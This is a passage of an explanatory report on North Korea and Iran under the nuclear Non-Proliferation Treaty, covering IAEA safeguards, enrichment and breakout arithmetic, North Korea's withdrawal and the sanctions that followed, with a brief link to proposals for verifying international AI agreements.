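# North Korea and Iran as nuclear holdouts, and what they teach about AI agreements

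## The treaty, the inspectors and what counts as a holdout

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, nearly every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons or, for the five members that already had them, not to pass them on. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and has been in force since March 1970. About 190 states belong to it, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. North Korea and Iran are its two hardest cases. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and built an arsenal. Iran joined and has never left, but it hid parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors and later enriched uranium to a level close to weapons-grade. Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Both cases raise the questions of what a member may lawfully do with uranium and how easily it can leave.

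### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which exploded its first device in 1974, would have to give up its arsenal to join.

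Members without nuclear weapons promise under Article II not to make them, acquire them or seek help in making them. Under Article III they also accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" under Article IV to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology agree to share it. Under Article VI every member, including the five nuclear powers, agrees to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

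The non-nuclear states give firmer commitments than they get in return. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, notes in the magazine Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. Article IV is also vague, because it does not mention enrichment. Iran says its right to nuclear energy includes enriching uranium on its own soil, and American governments have mostly disagreed. Iran's envoy defended that right again at the UN General Assembly in October 2026 and accused the IAEA and the Security Council of hypocrisy, according to *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026), a report from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The ambiguity matters because a plant that makes reactor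 fuel can also make bomb material, so a state can meet all its obligations and still come within what Robichaud calls "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

Under Article X, any member may withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give three months' notice to all the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are, but nobody has to approve its reasons. The notice period gives other governments time to react, but the treaty sets no penalty for leaving and does not require a state to return technology it obtained as a member. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995 without changing this clause. North Korea is the only state that has invoked it, and the other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid.

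### How the inspectors work

A member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material and hands over the designs of its plants. Inspectors compare each plant's books with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. States once had until 180 days before bringing nuclear material into a new plant to submit its preliminary design. In 1992 the IAEA's Board moved that deadline up to the moment a government decides to build. These safeguards are meant to deter cheating by making early detection likely, but the IAEA (2022) concedes in its *Safeguards Glossary* that it cannot give absolute assurance.

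The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, including any that a state has failed to declare. But inspectors long concentrated on declared sites, and states that wanted to cheat used undeclared ones. Iraq was a member of the treaty when UN inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme there after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria built a reactor that could make plutonium, the other main bomb material, and it stayed undetected until Israel bombed it in 2007. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, concluded in a 2026 analysis that the greatest danger lies in what states conceal.

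The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement whose standard text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry, starting with its uranium mines, and lets inspectors come at short notice and take environmental samples at places it never declared. Uranium particles in dust can reveal undeclared enrichment. After a long evaluation, the agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but only if both the protocol and the basic agreement are in force. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025. According to a 2026 statement by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, 75 states had received this wider conclusion and another 63 were still being evaluated. Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and has applied it only provisionally.

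Inspectors who find a breach cannot punish it. Their findings go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member governments. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear industries, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two years. The Board decides whether the state is in non-compliance and, if so, reports it to the Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of five security agreements, stress that the IAEA's role ends with supplying information. Only the Council can authorise force or order sanctions that bind every UN member. Each government then has to carry out the sanctions at home.

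The five Council members with vetoes are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. An inspectors' finding must therefore pass through two political bodies, the Board and the Council, before it leads to collective action, and a single veto-holder friendly to the accused state can block that action in the Council. States can still impose their own sanctions, as the United States has often done. The reporting process has worked for both North Korea and Iran, in that the agency's findings reached the Council. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) records that in February 2003 the Board reported North Korea's continued non-compliance and told the Council that the agency could no longer verify where the country's nuclear material was going. The Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, which the IAEA (2026) still lists in its reports.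 In February 2026 the agency was still sending its findings to the Board and the Council in parallel, including *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2026/8)* (2026).

### Why 60% is close to 90%

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, usually in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so engineers link hundreds in series. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to about 4%. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%.

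Uranium enriched to 60% is much more than two-thirds of the way to 90%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. A perfect plant, one that removed only uranium-238, would have to discard about 825 atoms to reach 4%, about 163 more to reach 60%, and about 4 more to reach 90%.

Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, which engineers call tails, and they measure effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *W* kilograms of tails, with uranium-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*. The work is

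*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

Since no uranium disappears, *F* = *P*(*p* − *w*)/(*f* − *w*) and *W* = *F* − *P*. For one kilogram of 90% uranium, the formula gives these figures:

| Starting material | Uranium-235 in the tails | Feed needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.71%) | 0.3% | 218 kg | 193 units |
| Reactor-grade (4%) | 0.3% | 24 kg | 65 units |
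| 60% uranium | 20% | 1.75 kg | 2.2 units |

Two-thirds of the work is done by the time uranium is fit for a power reactor, which is why diplomats worry about civilian enrichment plants. At 60% enrichment, barely 1% of the work remains. The bottom row understates the remaining work a little because it assumes a state in a hurry that leaves its tails at 20% and perhaps reuses them later. If the state stripped the tails down to 0.3%, the last step would take about 4.5 units, still a small fraction of 193.

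The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive. That amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these are planning figures that help set how often inspectors visit, though people often mistake them for the minimum a weapon requires. Moore also points out that the US Department of Energy, working from different assumptions, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA halved its plutonium figure to match, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore already considers too small.

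Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 comes to about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of separative work and six tonnes of feed, while producing it from 60% uranium takes about 62 units and 49 kilograms of feed. A hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need thirteen months in the first case and under five days in the second. A real plant would lose some time rearranging its centrifuges, but the difference explains why Iran's stock of 60% uranium alarmed other governments.

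Once a state has enough enriched uranium gas for a bomb, it must still turn the gas into metal, shape it and fit it into a working device, so a short breakout time does not mean a bomb within days. The IAEA estimates that making metal components from high enriched uranium compounds takes one to three weeks, on the generous assumption that every facility exists, the processes have passed their tests and the non-nuclear parts are ready. Breakout time also does not cover plants that inspectors do not know about, and the Iraqi and Syrian cases suggest that a state is more likely to cheat by using one of those.

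### Outside, gone, or accused

Here, a holdout is a state that refuses, breaks or leaves an agreement that most others keep, and persists under pressure. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join the NPT, so they broke no promise under it when they built their weapons (Israel has never officially confirmed that it has any). The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, points out that all three have still placed some civilian facilities under safeguards. India also has an Additional Protocol in force. North Korea is the only state that joined, obtained the benefits of membership, and left.

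Iran is harder to classify. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, the IAEA investigated and found that Iran had violated its obligations. The Stimson Center's summary of the years since includes undeclared activities and incomplete disclosures. On that record, Iran broke the agreement and continued to do so. Iran's government rejects that description and says its programme is peaceful. Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said in October 2026 that Iran was still a member for now, and that it had fully kept its commitments since 1970 but had been attacked militarily anyway. His claim of full compliance is hard to reconcile with the IAEA Board's findings. But Iran's case has some force, because it has never tested a nuclear weapon and, by the IAEA's account, was keeping to the limits of its 2015 nuclear deal when the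 United States withdrew in 2018. Calling Iran a holdout is contested, and anyone who uses the word should say which agreement and which years they mean.

Iran's status could also change soon. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said the government had not decided whether to leave the treaty and that the choice would depend on Washington, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He added that Iran still held to the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against atomic weapons, but he would not guarantee that it would in the future. By November members of parliament were openly debating an exit, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. Ten days later a senior lawmaker, Ebrahim Azizi, said several withdrawal bills were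 ready and awaited a decision from the leadership, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

People who want international limits on artificial intelligence study these cases because they expect to face the same kinds of state. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for it. Most proposals look for a physical bottleneck to control, as the NPT does with enriched uranium. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs need many AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, in data centres that outsiders can locate. Robichaud thinks computing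 power is the most likely choke point but that the analogy is imperfect, because inspectors know which nuclear activities lead towards a bomb, while experts disagree about which AI activities are unsafe, and outsiders cannot easily tell what a cluster of chips is doing. Wasil and colleagues wrote their case studies with such agreements in mind, and one draft treaty to halt superintelligence cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with states that will not comply.

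## How North Korea left the treaty, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 because it wanted power reactors from the Soviet Union, which would not consider supplying them to a non-member. The Soviet Union collapsed before it delivered any. As Fischer (1997) explains in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, a new member has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. During that time it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and built most of a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel.

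The Yongbyon reactor suited civilian and military programmes equally well. Hecker (2010), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, explains in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* that gas-cooled graphite reactors run on natural uranium, so a country can build them without mastering enrichment. They also make weapons-grade plutonium while they generate power. The Yongbyon reactor made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

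### A declaration that did not match the samples

The safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material and plants to the IAEA. The list included two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory", which was in fact the plutonium plant. North Korea also showed inspectors a little under 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. It said it had separated it all in a single operation in 1990 from a few damaged fuel rods.

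Inspectors took samples to test that account, and Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes what the laboratories found. Some samples were swipes from the inside of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is

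2^(*t*/14.3) − 1,

or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single operation in 1990 should have left residue of one age. The measurements pointed to three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Two other checks contradicted the declaration. Plutonium and the waste from separating it should have the same share of plutonium-240 if both came from the same rods. The shares differed, so North Korea had probably processed other rods as well. The isotopes also implied that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed, and so contained more plutonium. North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel had burned. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box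 results.

Nobody could tell how much plutonium was missing. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) did not settle whether the amount was "grams or kilograms". Albright, who also drew on intelligence estimates, thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. Hecker later estimated roughly 2 to 10 kilograms.

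Reprocessing waste could have settled the matter, because it carries traces of every operation. In the autumn of 1992 the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two suspected waste stores that North Korea had not declared. Older photographs of one site showed a two-storey building beside the plutonium plant, with trenches between the two that looked like pipe runs. Later photographs showed earth heaped around the lower floor, which made the building appear to have only one storey. Inspectors had already visited it in September and seen a one-storey building under military control. When they asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from a third party.

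In February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, demanded a special inspection. Standard safeguards agreements give the agency this power when a state's own information is inadequate, but the agency had never tried to use it at an undeclared site. The Board of Governors backed Blix on 25 February and asked for a report within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

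### The first exit and the plan to bomb Yongbyon

North Korea's withdrawal notice cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and bias among the inspectors as its reasons, according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005). The IAEA replied that safeguards stayed in force during the three-month notice period, and on 1 April its Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. The Council had declared in January 1992 that it would take "appropriate measures" over any violation the agency reported. On 11 May 1993 it passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply and to reconsider its withdrawal but set no penalty if it did neither. China and Pakistan abstained.

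The United States then opened direct talks, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. Inspectors could still service their cameras and seals but could not investigate the missing plutonium. By December Blix was telling the Board that such limited access no longer provided any meaningful assurance.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the reactor. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core to find out whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea claimed, or whether an earlier load had already gone for reprocessing. Crews worked around the clock with a machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by early June the IAEA could no longer pick out the rods it needed. North Korea offered samples from the storage pool instead, but nobody could tell where in the core those rods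 had been. Albright estimated that the discharged fuel held 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five bombs.

Washington sought UN sanctions, but China and Japan resisted. North Korea repeated an earlier warning that sanctions would mean war. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was planning an attack. In Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, William Perry, then defence secretary, and Ashton Carter, one of his senior officials, recalled a detailed plan to hit the reactor with precision-guided bombs. They were "highly confident" of destroying it without releasing radioactivity.

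But they expected a war to follow, and North Korea had hundreds of guns within range of Seoul. South Korea's defence minister warned Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to a record that the National Security Archive (2014) obtained. The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war* reports that the Pentagon estimated 52,000 American casualties in the first three months, and the news site Newser adds a figure of 490,000 for the South Korean military. Bombing the reactor would also have done nothing about any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden.

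Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in mid-June, obtained an offer from North Korean leader Kim Il Sung to freeze the programme, and announced it on CNN. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* argues that after the broadcast Clinton could hardly have ordered a strike. On 22 June Clinton accepted the freeze and suspended the push for sanctions. Kim died two weeks later, but the talks continued.

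### What the Agreed Framework bought

The two governments signed the deal in Geneva that October, and the IAEA circulated the text as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). North Korea would stop its reactors and plutonium plant and eventually dismantle them. In exchange, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, whose fuel is harder to turn into bomb material. It would also supply heavy oil until the first of these reactors was running. Fischer puts the estimated cost of the reactors at $4 billion, more than half of it from South Korea.

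| Promise in 1994 | Position by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| Two reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in total, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002 |
| 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year | 1.9 million tons had arrived by July 1999; the consortium stopped shipments in December 2002 |
| Steps towards normal political and economic relations | High-level visits in 2000, but no diplomatic relations |
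| North Korean freeze within a month, under IAEA monitoring | The freeze held for eight years, until December 2002 |
| Full North Korean compliance with safeguards before key reactor parts arrived | 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main issues |

The last promise was the weakest part of the deal because it put off any inspection of the two waste sites for at least five years. Fischer thinks Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already made, as long as North Korea made no more. American critics complained that North Korea was getting modern reactors and free oil for stopping something it should never have started, but Fischer notes that none of them offered a credible alternative.

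The United States fell behind early. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), which did not expect the reactors until well beyond 2010. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the late 1990s, a senator noted that the consortium had delivered only 152,000 tons so far that year and was $47 million in debt. Hecker blames Congress for withholding money, but the senator said Congress had granted everything the president requested for oil, and he suspected the White House of asking for too little. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), testimony from Congress's audit office, also mentions reports that North Korea had diverted some of the oil and resold part of it abroad.

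A clash over inspections was coming anyway. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency calculated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's original declaration. To finish before the first key reactor parts were due in mid-2005, it had to start by about the beginning of 2002, but North Korea would not discuss a schedule.

The freeze did, however, prevent a great deal of plutonium production. How much depends on whether North Korea would have finished its two larger reactors. Fischer says the 50-megawatt one was due for completion in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms a year. Albright and Higgins (2000), in *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea*, calculated that all three reactors together, which they thought would have been running by about 2000, could have made 210 to 280 kilograms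 a year. Combining those figures with Hecker's 6 kilograms for the small reactor gives three rough totals for the eight years of the freeze:

| Reactors running if there had been no freeze | Plutonium a year | Total, 1995–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 6 kg | about 50 kg |
| Small reactor, plus the 50-megawatt reactor from 1996 | 46–56 kg | 330–400 kg |
| Both of these, plus the 200-megawatt reactor from 2000 | 210–280 kg | 820–1,070 kg |

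The bottom row is probably too high. North Korea's plant could separate only 60 to 70 kilograms of plutonium a year, or perhaps twice that once a second line was finished, so much of the plutonium would have stayed in the spent fuel. The country's economic collapse could also have delayed construction. The top row is too low if the 50-megawatt reactor was a year from completion. A few hundred kilograms is a reasonable guess. At the 5 kilograms per weapon that Albright and Higgins assume, the middle row comes to 65 to 80 bombs. Hecker, writing in 2010, thought that an unchecked programme could by then have produced a hundred weapons or more, whereas North Korea had enough plutonium for four to eight.

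Some of this effect lasted. North Korea restarted the small reactor in 2003 but had still not completed either of the larger ones when Hecker wrote. However, the fuel rods it had unloaded in 1994 were still in the pool at Yongbyon when the freeze ended, although an American team had packed them for eventual removal from the country. The deal therefore only delayed North Korea's access to the plutonium in them.

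### Enrichment and the second exit

Relations were at their best in October 2000, when a senior North Korean officer visited the White House and the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent towards the other. The Bush administration, which took office three months later, opposed the Agreed Framework. In October 2002 its envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang with intelligence about a secret enrichment programme, and Washington announced that they had admitted to it. North Korea later denied having such a programme. Hecker considers the evidence for the programme overwhelming, though it was less clear how far the work had progressed by 2002. He quotes Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's deputy foreign minister, telling the Americans that if the country disarmed under pressure it would end up like Yugoslavia or the Taliban.

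The deal collapsed in late 2002. In mid-November the reactor consortium voted to stop the oil shipments, starting with December's. North Korea announced on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze. It began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, and ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. In the same announcement, according to PBS (2003), it said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". A year later, officials at Yongbyon handed Hecker a sealed jar holding nearly half a pound of plutonium, to convince Washington that North Korea had a deterrent.

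### Was one day's notice enough?

North Korea argued that it had only one day of Article X's three months' notice left to serve, because it had served the rest in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. It had been building this argument for years. The anti-nuclear group WISE reported in 1993 that Western lawyers thought a state that suspends its withdrawal is still a member, while Pyongyang held that it had left and was only delaying the effects so that talks could continue. In a 1994 letter to the Security Council (United Nations, 1994), North Korea claimed a "unique" status under the treaty and argued that the United States had accepted this status by agreeing to limited inspections.

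The treaty has no provision for suspending a notice or for counting the days already served toward a later withdrawal, and most of the documents weigh against North Korea's claim that its 1993 notice was still running. That notice already gave the reasons that Article X demands, yet North Korea published a long new statement of its reasons in January 2003, which it should not have needed if the old notice was still in force. It had also promised in the Agreed Framework to "remain a party" to the NPT, which is inconsistent with thinking it had already left. Mohamed ElBaradei, by then head of the IAEA, insisted that a withdrawal could take effect only after three months, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

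Even on ElBaradei's view, the announcement of 10 January could serve as a fresh notice, which would have run out on 10 April, so most of the dispute is about three months in early 2003. Japan, however, said in April that North Korea was still bound because it had not followed the procedure, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. North Korea's later bombs all violated the NPT if Japan was right, but not if the withdrawal took effect in January or April. Its earlier breaches of safeguards stand in either case. No court or committee has the job of deciding, and the United States, Britain and Russia, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official records, had issued no statement on North Korea's claim by April 2003, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*.

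The Security Council could have acted under either reading, since it can impose sanctions on any state it judges a threat to peace. But it passed no resolution on the withdrawal or on the Board's non-compliance report of February 2003. Two years later, the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticized the Council for still ignoring the withdrawal even though North Korea had repeatedly said it meant to build nuclear weapons.

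Diplomacy moved to the Six-Party Talks among North Korea, the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, which Hecker says North Korea joined only under Chinese pressure. On 19 September 2005 North Korea signed a joint statement on giving up its nuclear programme. The United States imposed financial sanctions at about the same time, and North Korea treated them as a breach of the new agreement and left the talks. It fired a long-range rocket in July 2006 and tested a nuclear device on 9 October. The test was a partial failure, with a yield that Hecker puts at slightly under 1 kiloton, compared with about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb. Five days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, its first binding measure against North Korea and the start of UN sanctions.

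### Detected, and then what?

Scholars disagree about whether this record counts against the treaty. In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) argue that the NPT and the IAEA should not be judged by whether a new nuclear state appears, because neither has any power to enforce. They can only expose cheating so that others can act, and Peh and Park think they did that well. Inspectors found the false declaration within months, the Board's finding gave the Council its legal basis for Resolution 825, and the same evidence helped Washington press for sanctions and then negotiate the freeze.

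The argument holds up for the plutonium. About a year after the Iraqi failure came to light, the IAEA's chemists used traces of dust to show that North Korea had lied. However, the agency needed American satellites to find the waste sites, and it never established how much plutonium was missing. The enrichment programme is harder to reconcile with the argument. Peh and Park concede that the Agreed Framework kept the IAEA from finding it by confining inspectors to Yongbyon and one other reactor site. The Stimson Center calls North Korea a case of verification failure, which is a fair description of the enrichment programme but a poor one of what happened in 1992. Peh and Park end their study at the withdrawal because they consider North Korea's status after that a political question. North Korea had by then announced what it was doing, so detection hardly mattered, and the Council still passed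 no resolution.

In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Pierre Goldschmidt (2018), who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, focuses more on what happened after the cheating came to light. He counts 13 years between the first report to the UN Security Council and its first binding resolution, which he considers "much too mild" and much too late. He mostly blames China, which until 2017 opposed any sanctions that might bring down the North Korean government, send refugees across the border and leave American troops next door. He also thinks the rules made inaction easy, because neither a finding of non-compliance nor a withdrawal triggered an automatic response.

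Goldschmidt wants the Security Council to agree on its responses before anyone knows which country they will apply to. Under one standing resolution, when the IAEA reported a state for non-compliance, the Council would automatically order it to give inspectors wider access and suspend its work on nuclear fuel. If the state had not complied within 60 days, the Council would meet to consider sanctions. A second resolution would declare that any withdrawal from the NPT threatens international peace, and the five permanent members would state that none of them intended to veto sanctions alone. Because the treaty's safeguards lapse when a state leaves, Goldschmidt also wants every plant that makes or reprocesses nuclear fuel to have its own agreement with the IAEA, of an older type that survives withdrawal.

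None of this was in force when Goldschmidt wrote, although governments had proposed parts of it. France and Germany proposed in 2004, and the European Union in 2005, that a departing state's nuclear plants stay under safeguards. In 2009 the Security Council passed Resolution 1887, which urges exporters to make that a condition of sale. It is not binding, and it does not cover plants that a country builds itself, as North Korea built its reactor and plutonium plant. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, expects a state that leaves to accept new inspections or return the equipment, which Goldschmidt finds unrealistic. In 2014 he privately urged American officials to demand separate agreements for each of Iran's plants. The 2015 deal did not include them, and Iran's safeguards agreement would lapse if it left the NPT.

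These measures probably would not have stopped North Korea. The Board reported the country to the Council in April 1993, less than two months after demanding the special inspection, so the delay Goldschmidt complains of came later, when governments disagreed about what to do. His standing resolutions would force those governments to meet, but would leave the veto in place and the severity of any sanctions undecided. A promise not to cast the only veto might have put some pressure on China, but it would not have been binding. North Korea already had safeguards that would survive withdrawal, under an older type of agreement signed in 1977 for its Soviet-built research reactor, but it expelled the inspectors anyway.

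## North Korea under sanctions, 2006–2026

Resolution 1718 left ordinary trade almost untouched. It banned the sale of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods to North Korea, and required governments to freeze the assets of people and firms in the weapons programme. The Security Council added more sanctions after the nuclear tests of 2009 and 2013, still aimed mainly at arms and the banks that handled payments for them. In 2016 and 2017 North Korea carried out three more nuclear tests and fired its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and the Council extended sanctions to the wider economy.

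### From luxury goods to oil

A chronology by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, matches each of the 2016 and 2017 resolutions to the test that prompted it. With the earlier ones added, the main steps were these:

| Resolution | Trigger | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, weapons technology and luxury goods |
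| 1874, June 2009 | Second test | Ban on nearly all arms exports; cargo inspections; a UN panel of experts |
| 2094, March 2013 | Third test | Limits on banking and on couriers carrying cash |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth test | Ban on aviation fuel; first limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth test | Cap on coal; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
| 2371, August 2017 | Two ICBM tests | Total ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
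| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports; first cap on refined oil |
| 2397, December 2017 | A third ICBM test | Lower cap on refined oil; cap on crude; workers abroad to go home |

The UN Security Council took three attempts to ban North Korea's coal exports. Its March 2016 resolution exempted sales that served North Koreans' "livelihood", but nobody could check which sales qualified, and China bought a record 22.5 million tonnes that year. The Council then capped coal exports, and eight months later banned them entirely. Coal was the country's largest source of external revenue, according to a summary of the ban in The Washington Times (2017).

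The UN's oil caps were less severe than the limit on refined products suggests. North Korea imported about 4.5 million barrels of petrol, diesel and other refined products in 2016, according to a fact sheet reposted as London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017). The final cap of 500,000 barrels a year cut that by 89%. But the Security Council capped crude at 4 million barrels a year, which the American Society of International Law describes as the existing level. Most of the crude comes through a pipeline from China, and China would not agree to close it. The law firm Steptoe noted that the September 2017 resolution avoided steps likely to cause a crisis on the peninsula in the near term.

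Many governments did little to enforce these rules. By February 2017, 116 of the UN's 193 members had not even filed a report on what they were doing, according to the encyclopaedia article *International sanctions against North Korea*.

### What the sanctions cost

South Korea's trade agency compiles North Korea's trade figures from other countries' customs records, and South Korea's central bank estimates the North's economic growth. The table shows these figures beside estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) of how many warheads North Korea had each January.

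| Year | Exports | Imports | Economic growth | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $3.7 billion | +3.9% | about 10 |
| 2018 | $0.24 billion | $2.6 billion | −4.1% | 10–20 |
| 2020 | $0.09 billion | $0.8 billion | −4.5% | 30–40 |
| 2022 | $0.16 billion | $1.4 billion | −0.2% | about 20, with material for 45–55 |
| 2024 | $0.36 billion | $2.3 billion | +3.7% | about 50, with material for up to 90 |

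(The apparent drop in warheads between 2020 and 2022 is a change of method. SIPRI used to count the warheads that North Korea could have built from its plutonium and enriched uranium, and later began to estimate separately how many it had assembled.)

Recorded exports fell by more than 90% in two years, about as large a drop as sanctions have caused in any country's trade. Imports fell by only 30%, leaving a trade deficit of more than $2 billion in 2018, which North Korea must have covered from its reserves or from unrecorded income. Trade collapsed again in 2020, mostly because the government closed the border against Covid-19 and kept out even legal goods. The growth figures are rough because North Korea publishes almost no statistics.

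Sanctions harmed civilians, though nobody has a good figure for how much. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Food Programme estimated in 2019 that 10.1 million North Koreans, about 40% of the population, did not have enough food after the worst harvest in ten years. They blamed drought, heat and floods first, and then shortages of fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, which sanctions made worse. A report for the campaign Korea Peace Now calculated that 3,968 people, most of them children under five, died in 2018 because UN aid programmes were delayed or short of money. The calculation multiplies the aid that never arrived by the lives it should have saved, so it also counts deaths that followed from donors simply giving less. Sanctions did obstruct aid, though. Resolution 2397 bans sales of nearly all machinery and metal goods, so aid groups had to apply for permission to bring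 in basic medical and farm equipment, and banks often refused to handle their money.

North Korea's missiles improved over the same years. It fired about 70 ballistic missiles in 2022, more than in any earlier year, and in 2023 it tested its first solid-fuel ICBM, which crews can launch faster because they do not have to fuel it first. North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017. In 2018 it announced that it had achieved its goals and blew up the entrances to two tunnels at its test site, but in 2022 it began restoring tunnels there. The US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that North Korea could conduct a seventh test whenever it chose, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

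### How the goods and money got through

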